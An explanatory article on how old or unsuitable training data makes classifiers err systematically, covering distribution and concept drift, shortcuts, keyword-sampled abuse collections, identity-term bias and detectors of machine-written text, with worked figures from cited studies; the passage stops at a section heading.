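# How outdated or unsuitable training data causes systematic classifier errors, and how generated tests reveal them

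## What a classifier learns from its data and what held-out accuracy measures

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are the programs that some newspapers use to pick out abusive comments. To build one, developers collect examples, and people label each one with a category. A learning procedure then adjusts the model until its answers match the labels in this training data as closely as possible. If the examples are old, come from an unsuitable source or have wrong labels, the classifier tends to repeat the same mistake across a whole group of inputs. The usual way of evaluating classifiers can miss such mistakes completely.

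### Why developers hold some data back

A model can do well on its training data by memorising it. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to every past paper and scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but may be unable to answer new ones. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and scores about 90% whether the questions are old or new. If both were tested only on past papers, the memoriser would look like the better student. This is a practical worry with neural networks, which can fit even randomly assigned labels.

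Before training, developers set aside part of the data, usually at random, and test the finished classifier on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The part set aside is the held-out set, and held-out accuracy is the share of its examples that the classifier labels correctly. The worked example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so the accuracy is 40/50, or 80%.

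Nobody cares much about those 50 examples for their own sake. They stand in for all the inputs the classifier will meet later. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate the two quantities. The empirical error is the average error over the n examples in the held-out set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's answer for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the recorded label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that accuracy is 1 − R̂(f). The expected error R(f) is the same average taken over the whole population from which the examples came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading one as an estimate of the other:

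- The held-out examples are independent of the model, so developers have not trained on them.
- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- There are enough of them.

The last condition can be quantified. With 1,000 held-out examples and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy varies by chance but falls within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value 19 times out of 20. Most problems with old or unsuitable data arise when the condition about one fixed distribution is not met.

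### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which makes it a poor measure when one category is rare. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) studied 256,173 comments that readers had sent to a large German newspaper. The newspaper's moderators had rejected 16,850 of them, about one in fifteen. A filter that let every comment through would be 93.4% accurate on this collection but would catch no abuse.

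Two other measures, precision and recall, describe performance on the rare category directly. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 comments, 650 of them abusive, and flags 800, of which 520 are abusive. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 520/800, or 65%. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the filter flags, here 520/650, or 80%. Which one to favour depends on how the flagged comments are handled. Justen and colleagues point out that when moderators check every flagged comment, high recall is worth some loss of precision, since a moderator can still approve a harmless comment.

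F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This filter's F1 score is 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55. Accuracy on the same 10,000 comments is 95.9%, because most of them are harmless and the filter classifies those well.

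*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on how common each category is, so they can change even when the classifier does not. If the share of abuse in the example above doubled to 1,300 comments in 10,000, and the filter still found 80% of the abuse and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments, precision would rise from 65% to 80% and F1 from 0.72 to 0.80, while accuracy would fall to 94.8%. Anyone comparing F1 scores from two years or two websites should first check the share of each category.

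### What a random split cannot show

The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. A random split makes this roughly true of the training data and the held-out set, because both come from the same collection, but no split can make it true of next year's inputs. According to Dive into Deep Learning, without this assumption or a weaker one, we can't conclude anything about performance on new data.

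A random split therefore gives the test set the same gaps as the training set. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, describes a face detector that did well on all the benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture. The training set had no such pictures, so a test set split at random from the same collection would have had none either. Time produces the same kind of gap. Justen and colleagues object to random splits in comment moderation because the training and test comments then come from the same months, whereas a working filter only sees comments written after its training data.

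A classifier can also learn labelling mistakes if they follow a pattern, and held-out accuracy may not reveal them because it measures agreement with the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are right. If careless clicks flip 3% of the labels at random, no classifier can predict which ones, and even a perfect classifier would score only about 97% on the held-out set. If the annotators instead share a misunderstanding and mark the same sort of sarcastic abuse as harmless every time, again in 3% of posts, a classifier can learn that pattern. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, so each copied error counts as a correct answer, and a classifier that correctly labelled these posts as abusive would lose up to 3 points.

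### Three ways the world can differ from the collection

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The joint probability p(x, y) describes how often each pairing of input and label turns up. Distribution shift is any difference between the p(x, y) behind the training data and the p(x, y) that the classifier meets in use, which is also how Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, sets up the problem. The joint probability can be taken apart in two equivalent ways:

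p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

The bar means "given", so p(y|x) is the probability of a label once the input is known. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the kinds of shift by which of these probabilities change.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, p(x), that leaves p(y|x) the same ("covariates" are the features of the input). For example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and then people send it cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so p(y|x) has not changed. The shift can cause errors because the learned rule is an approximation that developers have only checked where they had examples. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards inputs that were sparse in the earlier data from a shift towards inputs that were missing from it. Some shifts of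 either kind do no harm because the classifier still handles the new inputs well.

**Label shift** is a change in the frequency of labels, p(y), while p(x|y) stays fixed. Flu, for example, is rare in July and common in January, but it produces the same symptoms in both months. A diagnostic classifier tuned to July will therefore predict flu too rarely in January. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, and González and colleagues count at least six other names for it.

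**The correct label for the same input can change, which is a change in p(y|x).** Suppose a person who follows a news site loses interest in football and takes up gardening. The site publishes the same mix of articles, but different ones now deserve the label "interesting". A survey by Gama et al. (2013) uses a news reader's changing interests as its typical case of "real" concept drift. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness change in a similar way. This kind of change is the hardest to notice from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning describes a world in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats". The pictures are the same as yesterday's, so someone has to collect new labels to discover that every answer is now wrong.

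In the flu example, a change in how common flu is also changes p(y|x). Suppose 90% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 1% of patients have flu, about 8% of those with a cough have it; when 20% of patients have flu, the figure is 69%. The definition of flu is the same in both cases. González and colleagues accordingly list p(y|x) among the things that label shift changes. When the input determines the label with certainty, a change in label frequency does not affect p(y|x). If concept drift were defined only as a change in p(y|x), the winter flu season would count as concept drift, so it helps to add the condition that the correct label for the same input has changed.

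Authors define concept drift differently. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, use the term for any change over time in p(x, y), as do Justen and colleagues. Both divide it into "virtual" drift, in the inputs, and "real" drift, in p(y|x). *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which "time" can stand for a location or a computer in a network. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) defines concept drift more narrowly as a change in p(y|x), although it also refers to a virtual variety. Here the term has the narrow sense of a change over time in which label is correct for the same input. It matters which sense an author means because the remedies differ. Software can often detect a change in the inputs without labels, but as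 Cerqueira and colleagues note, detecting a change in p(y|x) typically takes labelled data.

### Systematic and scattered errors

Systematic error is a high error rate on a group of inputs that share a describable feature. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier has this problem. Two classifiers can both be 95% accurate when one makes scattered, unrelated mistakes and the other is nearly perfect on most inputs but wrong most of the time on one recognisable group.

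*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a systematic error on a group z as a large difference between the classifier's expected error on the group, R_f(z), and the baseline error, R_B(z), that would remain even for an ideal classifier. Subtracting the baseline rules out groups that are hard for everyone, such as photographs too blurred for anybody to identify. In one of the paper's examples, an older image classifier was much more likely to label minivans as snowplows when they were orange, small in the frame and seen from behind in a snowy forest. Groups like this are rare in the training data, which makes errors on them more likely, and equally rare in a held-out set from the same source, which makes the errors harder to find.

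An invented example puts the pieces together. A website trains a filter for abusive comments on posts from 2019 and is still using it in 2026. In between, a word that was harmless has become an insult. Held-out accuracy, measured on 2019 posts, is 95%. Posts that use the new insult make up 2% of current traffic, and the filter misses 60% of them. (It catches the other 40% because those posts contain older abuse as well.) Suppose that it is still 95% accurate on everything else. Its overall accuracy in 2026 is then

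0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.939

or 93.9%. A failure that lets through most of the posts using a current insult costs 1.1 points of accuracy. Put in numbers of posts, 100,000 comments include 2,000 with the new insult, of which the filter misses 1,200. It makes another 4,900 mistakes on the remaining 98,000. One word, in 2% of the traffic, accounts for about a fifth of everything the filter gets wrong.

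The example is mainly concept drift, because the same sentence was harmless in 2019 and is abusive in 2026. The inputs have probably changed too, because people now use the word more often as an insult. Cerqueira and colleagues note that the categories can overlap in this way.

The failure does not affect accuracy on the 2019 held-out set. Posts containing the word are labelled "harmless" there, which was correct at the time, so a filter that lets them through is scored as correct. Enlarging the 2019 set tenfold would only make the 95% estimate more precise. Even a fresh random sample might not help much if the website looked only at total accuracy. Among 1,000 labelled posts from 2026, about 20 would contain the insult, and the resulting drop of 1.1 points is smaller than the 1.4 points that chance can produce in a sample of that size. The failure would be hard to overlook if the website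 counted those 20 posts separately, because the filter would misjudge about 12 of them.

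## How ageing training data produces consistent errors

The abuse filter from 2019 failed on a new insult because the language had changed since its training data was collected. Training data can age in several other ways. In most of them, testers can predict the direction of the errors, which helps them decide what to test.

### Unseen words and events

A classifier that counts words can't use a word that was missing from its training data. For example, a filter built in 2019 would ignore "coronavirus" in an April 2020 comment that blames a minority for the virus. It would judge the comment by the remaining words and, if those were ordinary, let it through. Such a filter therefore tends to miss abuse that depends on new vocabulary, while it still catches abuse that contains old swear words. Newer neural models split an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, so they don't ignore it completely,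 but the pieces may carry little information about what the word refers to.

New vocabulary tends to arrive in bursts. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, collected Reddit comments from 36 consecutive months. In their 2017 samples of comments about politics, the word piece "ugh" was never part of a name. In September 2018 it was part of a name in 107 of 5,000 such comments, because people were arguing about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The count fell to 67 in October and never rose above nine after December.

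Words like this fall out of use more slowly than they come into use. Training data therefore usually contains the vocabulary of the months before it was collected, but not that of the months after. Röttger and Pierrehumbert's models did better on comments that were older than their training data than on newer ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) likewise found that transfer from a later year to an earlier one worked better than the reverse. A classifier in use always has the harder task, because the text it labels is newer than its training data.

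*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Stepanova and Ross that performance on later data dropped mostly in the rarer categories. This is probably because rare categories have few training examples, so the classifier learns fewer cues for them and has fewer left to use when one goes out of date.

### Old words with new meanings

When a familiar word changes meaning, the classifier still applies the old association, so its errors lean towards the old meaning. Justen and colleagues mention "sick" and "wicked", which were once purely negative and can now be praise. A review classifier trained before the change will tend to mark some enthusiastic reviews as complaints. New insults cause the opposite error, and the classifier lets abuse through.

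A word often keeps its old meaning after it gains a new one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) narrowed 21,263 candidate terms to 19 English words with both a harmless and a hateful sense, including "snowflake", "karen" and "ratchet". Whether a filter misses the hateful sense of such a word or flags the harmless one depends on where its training data came from as well as when. The 2019 filter missed a new insult, but a filter trained on recent posts from hostile forums may flag "snowflake" in a comment about the weather.

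All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because they compared newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024 that came largely from extremist forums. In practice, words also move the other way, for instance when a community reclaims a slur, and an old filter then wrongly flags that community's posts. Franzese and colleagues offer their word list as material for testing moderation systems but did not run any classifiers on it, so it shows where to look for errors but not how common they are.

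### A change in how common the target is

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to tell from a single tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. In their data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, but by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

The effect on a classifier follows from Bayes' rule. Let r be the number of times more probable a tweet's wording is from a Republican than from a Democrat, and suppose for simplicity that each party's wording has not changed. Then

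odds that the author is a Republican = (Republican tweets / Democratic tweets) × r

If the ratio was exactly 2 to 1 in 2015, a classifier fitted to that year should answer "Republican" when 2r is greater than 1, or r is above 1/2. If the ratio was 1 to 2 in 2020, a classifier for that year should answer "Republican" only when r is above 2. The old classifier will therefore label every 2020 tweet with r between 1/2 and 2 as Republican, even though a Democrat more probably wrote it. Tweets with strong evidence either way still get the right label.

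As with the flu classifier tuned to July, the errors favour whichever category used to be common, and they occur mostly on ambiguous inputs. An abuse filter will flag too many harmless borderline comments if abuse has become rarer since its training data was collected.

### New labelling rules

Sometimes the inputs stay the same but people start judging them differently. Justen and colleagues give two examples from comment moderation: a new law on hate speech and a management decision to raise the threshold for rejecting comments. A classifier trained on the old decisions keeps applying the old rule. It lets through comments that moderators would now reject if the rule has become stricter, and blocks comments they would now approve if the rule has been relaxed. These errors all concern the kind of content that the rule covers, so testers who know about the change can easily test for them.

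Adding new decisions to the old ones may not solve the problem, because the training data then contains near-identical comments with opposite labels, and the older decisions may outnumber the newer ones. Relabelling the old examples would remove the contradiction, but Luu and colleagues warn that labels people give to old texts much later may be anachronistic, especially on questions such as what is controversial or socially acceptable.

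Justen and colleagues think that changes in language are more likely than changes in rules, but they did not measure the two separately. Their results below could therefore also reflect changes in the newspaper moderators' standards during the pandemic.

### A target that itself changes

Some malicious software contacts its operators through web addresses that an algorithm generates in bulk, and classifiers can be trained to recognise these addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three such classifiers on data from a given year and tested them on data from later years, up to 2025. The share of malicious addresses they missed rose sharply as the gap between training and test years grew. Classifiers trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the addresses generated by newer algorithms.

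These errors tend to be misses because the detector has learned the marks of particular algorithms, such as typical letter patterns, and a new algorithm doesn't leave them. Retraining helped only for a while, as detectors trained on 2023 data began with low error rates but got worse quickly within one or two years. Classifiers for other malicious software and chatbot safety filters have the same problem, and their opponents may also be changing their methods on purpose.

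### The German newspaper comments

Justen and colleagues used the 256,173 newspaper comments, which date from November 2018 to June 2020, to measure how much old training data harms a classifier. They first discarded approved comments at random until approved and rejected ones were equally common. They then built two training sets of the same size. One contained only comments from the first year, up to November 2019, and the other, the control set, was a random sample from the whole period. They tested both classifiers on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which was in either training set.

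The design keeps the newspaper, the amount of data, the learning method and the test comments the same, and changes only the period of the training data. The classifier with the control set reached an F1 of 0.632, and the one with older comments 0.590. This difference of 0.042 is an average over eight quite different months:

| Month | F1, control set | F1, older comments only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
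| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The gap is between 0.010 and 0.051 before March 2020, and between 0.085 and 0.117 from March on. The training data was only one month older in March than in February, so gradual ageing is unlikely to explain the jump. The obvious explanation is the pandemic. Words that first appeared in the test period include "corona", which came up 3,019 times in March and April alone, and the German words for compulsory masks and panic buying.

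The control classifier's score also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572. Justen and colleagues suggest this is because only 32.7% of the control set came from the test period, so about two thirds of it was old as well. The table therefore compares old data with a mostly old mixture, and an entirely recent training set of the same size might have done even better than the control. The control's score may instead have fallen because the later comments were harder to judge. Either way, the fall from 0.655 to 0.473 in the right-hand classifier overstates the effect of its older training data, and the gap between the two classifiers is the safer measure.

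These figures also don't show whether the older classifier missed abuse or flagged harmless comments. In March its precision was 0.633, its recall 0.603 and its F1 0.525. The F1 score for a single category can't be lower than both precision and recall, so these numbers must be averages, probably over the approved and rejected comments. It is plausible that unseen words led mainly to missed abuse here, but the published table does not confirm it.

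In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the collection into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training data, and by little or nothing when they were older. They suggest the difference arises because later news stories build on earlier ones and keep their vocabulary. They also cite Florio and others (2020), who found that the F1 of two classifiers for hateful Italian tweets fell by 0.227 and 0.284 within six months.

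The classifiers in the German study were simple by today's standards. They represented each comment as weighted counts of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so a word outside that list had no effect on the result. Models that cover language more broadly may remain accurate for longer as their training data ages.

### How much a year costs depends on the task

Luu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on eight tasks with data from social media, news, science and restaurant reviews. For each task they fixed a test period and varied the period of the training data, keeping the number of examples about the same. In one task, classifiers assigned tweets to one of two political parties. A classifier trained on 2015 tweets scored an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) on tweets from 2015 but 48.4, no better than guessing, on tweets from 2020. A classifier trained on 2020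 tweets scored 78.0 on the same 2020 test, so the older training data accounts for about 30 points of the 43-point drop. The rest of the drop occurred because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify, which is why the test period has to stay fixed when comparing training periods.

To compare tasks, Luu and colleagues calculated the average loss per period. Write S(t′→t) for the score of a classifier trained on period t′ and tested on period t. Then

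D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

The last factor makes losses from older training data negative and losses from newer training data positive. A straight line fitted to the values of D therefore slopes upwards, and its slope is the number of points lost for each period separating the training and test data. The result for a task is the average slope over all its test periods.

The loss was 7.72 points per period for predicting politicians' party affiliation, 5.46 for recognising which of three news outlets had published an article, and only 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Luu and colleagues had made the three news outlets equally common in every period, so a change in their frequency can't explain the news result. Something in the articles themselves must have changed.

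The type of text is part of the explanation. Restaurant reviewers used much the same vocabulary from year to year, while Twitter changed quickly. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, likewise found a smaller drop for book reviews than for social media, in data covering 6 to 19 years. But the type of text can't explain everything, because performance on another Twitter task, deciding whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organisation, fell by only 0.96 points per period. The sentence around a name probably gives the same clues in any year ("I met ..." or "we flew to ..."), whereas the subjects that separate the parties change with the news.

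Newer work finds the same decline beyond text. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested classifiers on yearbook photographs and scientific papers, along with a model that predicts scores from product reviews, and performance fell in all three as the gap in time widened. The features that most improved accuracy within the training period were also the first to lose their value later. However, Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the classifier with the best results in its own period usually remained the best in later years, which gives little reason to choose a less accurate model in the hope that it will last longer. Both findings can hold if the better model loses only part of its lead.

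### Fresh labels help more than fresh text

Modern text classifiers learn in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text by predicting missing words. In fine-tuning, it learns the actual task from labelled examples. If classifiers made errors mainly because new words were missing from their training data, developers could continue the pretraining on recent unlabelled text, which is easy to collect, and keep their old labels.

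Röttger and Pierrehumbert tested this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The model had to identify which of five political Reddit forums a comment came from. The five forums were equally common in every month, so changes in frequency do not explain the result. Fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled comments from the same month as the test comments gave an average F1 of 45.41, a relative improvement of 5.09% over the 43.21 from the same number of comments spread over all 36 months. The scores are low because the task is hard; guessing would give 20. When tested on December 2019, a model fine-tuned on April 2017 did 8.3% worse than one fine-tuned on the mixed sample.

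Further pretraining on the right month did almost nothing by comparison. Röttger and Pierrehumbert compared it with domain adaptation, which is further pretraining on text of the same kind without regard to its date:

| Further pretraining | F1, labels from all months | F1, labels from the right month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| Reddit news comments from all months | 43.84 | 46.02 |
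| Reddit news comments from the right month | 43.81 | 46.12 |

The model had learned about current events. It became better at predicting missing words in comments from that month, and it improved most on names in the news. But about two thirds of the word pieces behind that improvement appeared in more than one of the five forums, and the rest were too rare to matter much. When President Trump dismissed his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, a member of one forum expressed sympathy for Tillerson and a member of another insulted him. Recognising the name doesn't help the model much in telling the forums apart unless it has also learned who says what about him.

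Luu and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2. For the classifier trained on labels from 2015, further pretraining on tweets from 2020 raised the F1 on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8. Training on labels from 2020 raised it to 78.0 without further pretraining. In a task on scientific abstracts, further pretraining helped a great deal, but the date of the text made hardly any difference. When the labels came from 1980 to 1999 and the test papers from 2010 to 2016, pretraining on the old papers raised the F1 from 57.2 to 66.4, and pretraining on the new ones raised it to 66.8.

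This is fairly strong evidence that outdated vocabulary is not the main problem. Instead, the connection between words and labels seems to go out of date. However, both studies are from 2021 and used models that are small by today's standards. Röttger and Pierrehumbert also expect recent text to help more when an event concerns only one of the categories, or when the data covers decades.

A more recent experiment also found that new labelled data helps. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a study of language models and online forums, trained a BERT classifier once and measured its AUC over 52 weeks. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random example of the target than to a random example of anything else. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, and retraining every three months on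 all the data so far largely restored it. Some of the learned cues were probably pointing to the wrong category by then, because a classifier that simply recognised nothing would have an AUC near 0.5.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human-written text have a target that changes several times a year, as companies release new language models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) trained detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. Detectors caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites by the model version they had trained on, but they could lose accuracy on versions missing from their training data.

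*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) shows that such losses are not closely tied to elapsed time. Hao had seven OpenAI models answer two essay questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. He trained a separate detector for each model on 300 of its essays and 100 human ones. The detectors used measures of how predictable the essay and its sentences were to GPT-2, rather than the words themselves. Hao then tested every detector on every model's essays.

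Each detector worked well on essays by the model it was trained on. Detectors trained on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini also worked on essays by the others in that group, with AUC values above 0.8 and often above 0.9, even though GPT-4 (March 2023) and o3-mini (January 2025) were released almost two years apart. They generally failed on essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini, which came out in April 2025, only three months after o3-mini. Newer training data was no better in itself, since detectors trained on o4-mini or GPT-5 did badly on the older models. A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognised all of them very well.

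Newer machine-written text may still be harder to recognise whatever the training data. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, offer some evidence on this, because their detectors were not trained on labelled examples for the task. They used 15 general-purpose language models, grouped into three generations, to classify 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts by each of the 15 models. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the detectors classified as human and, in the last column, the share of human texts that they classified as machine-written.

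| Detectors | Missed, text by 2023 to early 2024 models | Missed, text by 2024–25 models | Missed, text by 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest detectors labelled nearly everything human. Detectors from 2024–25 caught more machine-written text but also wrongly flagged more than a third of the human authors. The 2026 detectors were far better on both counts. Hao wrote in March 2026 that asking a language model whether an essay is machine-written is highly unreliable. That fits the two older generations here, but not the newest. Even so, the 2026 detectors missed about twice as many texts by 2026 models as by earlier ones. These detectors were as new as the texts, so old labelled examples can't be the reason. Recent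 text seems somewhat harder to detect, but the quality of the detector made a much bigger difference. The oldest generation consists of only two models, so its row is weak evidence about models of that time in general.

In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend. They used examples from 31 language models to train two detectors to mark the machine-written passages in partly human-written texts. One detector's F1 was 0.11 higher for each year newer the language model was. The other's was 0.045 higher, which could easily be chance.

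Tolstykh and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models are easier to detect. The detectors reached an F1 of at most 0.50 on small open models, which were rare in the training data, and 0.83 to 0.90 on the leading commercial models, which made up most of it. The small open models included the oldest in the test, such as ruGPT from 2022 and the first Llama from 2023, so either age or poor coverage could explain the low scores. Tolstykh and colleagues consider poor coverage the likelier cause, but they could not fully separate the two because the test contained only 32 texts by small models and 4,539 by the leading commercial ones.

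A detector can sometimes recognise text from language models that were missing from its training data. In a related experiment, Tolstykh and colleagues trained a detector to classify whole texts, leaving out every model from one developer at a time. The F1 on the missing developer's text changed by about one point or less in all three cases. The full collection had 38 language models, and those that remained were apparently similar enough to the missing ones to make up for their absence. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested its trained detectors only on language models released after the training data had been collected, and the miss rates varied widely between those models. All of them were new to the detectors, so newness alone does not predict which models will have high miss rates.

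### When age is the cause

Old training data causes errors because it differs from current data. The remedy depends on whether the developers could have avoided this difference when they built the collection. Nobody could have collected comments about lockdowns in 2019, or essays by GPT-5 in 2023. Age causes the errors in such cases, and correcting them requires newer examples, with newer labels where the meaning or the rules have changed. Text from the small models in LLMTrace, however, was available when the developers trained their detectors, but the training data included too little of it. These errors come from that shortage rather than from age, and replacing old examples with new ones could make them worse.

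Developers who know the dates of their training examples can often find out whether the data is outdated or was unsuitable from the start by copying the design of Justen and colleagues. The design trains one classifier on older examples and another on newer ones, then tests both on the same recent test set. The two training sets have the same source, size and labelling process. If the newer set gives clearly better results, something has changed over time, and the categories or topics with the largest gap suggest what it was. If both classifiers fail on the same group of inputs, the source probably never contained enough examples of that group, or their labels were wrong from the start.

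## How unsuitable sources and labels produce consistent errors

Training data can be unsuitable even when it is new. Suppose a cow detector is trained on recent, correctly labelled photographs, nearly all showing cows in fields. In those photographs, green grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does. Metzen and colleagues cite an experiment by Beery and others in which image classifiers failed to recognise cows on a beach. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature, like the grass, that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

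When the cows in the training images all stand on grass, a classifier can match the labels by detecting either the cow or the grass, and the learning procedure doesn't favour one over the other. The cows in the held-out images stand on grass too, so answers based on grass still count as correct. The errors appear only in images that show a cow without grass or grass without a cow. A classifier that relies on grass will consistently miss the cow in the first case and report one in the second.

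### Examples found by keyword

Random samples contain very little abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain only 10 abusive ones. Most collectors therefore look where they expect abuse. Of the six English collections that Wiegand and colleagues compared, three started from something close to a random sample and added likely abuse, such as posts by blocked users. The other three relied on search terms or on pages about heated topics.

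The same word-based classifier was trained on each collection, and one score looked too high. Abuse without any abusive words should be hard to detect, and collections with a lot of it mostly had low scores. In a popular Twitter collection by Waseem and Hovy (2016), only 44.4% of the abusive tweets contained a known abusive word, yet the classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 (out of 100). It reached 71.8 on a collection where the share was 51.3%.

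The explanation lay in how Waseem and Hovy had searched. Their collection contained many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. To see which words gave the label away, Wiegand and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [ p(abuse | word) / p(abuse) ]

Words can be ranked by how much more often posts containing them are abusive than posts in general. In a Twitter collection close to a random sample, the top ten words were all insults, slurs or swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's collection, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

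Wiegand and colleagues then gave the classifier 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although a manual check found that at most 5% were. At most 25 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were therefore abusive, so precision was no higher than about 7%. The held-out score did not reflect this problem because the held-out tweets came from the same searches as the training tweets, and nearly all the football tweets from those searches were abusive.

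Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the collection, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore also do well by recognising how three people write, even on the held-out set, because a random split puts tweets by the same person in both the training data and the held-out set.

Classifiers trained on this collection scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five. A new source does not always cause such a drop. The two largest collections, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, both started from nearly random samples, and classifiers trained on one lost less than four points on the other.

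These collections differed in more than their sampling, however. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore drew both random and topic-based samples from each of two collections. The F1 for abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones in Wikipedia comments, and 33.7 and 28.9 in comments from another platform. Topic-based sampling made abuse harder to detect in both collections, but the choice of collection mattered more, since the two random samples differed by 32 points. This finding fairly corrects the comparison across six collections. It doesn't affect the football result, because Razo and Kübler did not test whether topic words cause false alarms in outside text.

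### Identity terms

A shortcut can also arise without any keyword search. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in the held-out set were toxic. If the rate was the same in the training data, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was roughly

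0.096 × 3% / 0.5% = 58%

A classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity is right more often than not on these pages. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues created 77,000 test cases by putting many identity terms into the same toxic and harmless sentences. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 additional passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. They also balanced these by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The AUC on the test cases rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the improvement did not come simply from having more text.

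On the ordinary held-out set, the AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959, which showed no benefit from the repair. Results on the test sentences did improve, but the gain was small and the sentences were artificial. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) followed up with a large test set of real online comments and with measures that compare the whole spread of scores between groups.

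### Two hospitals in one collection

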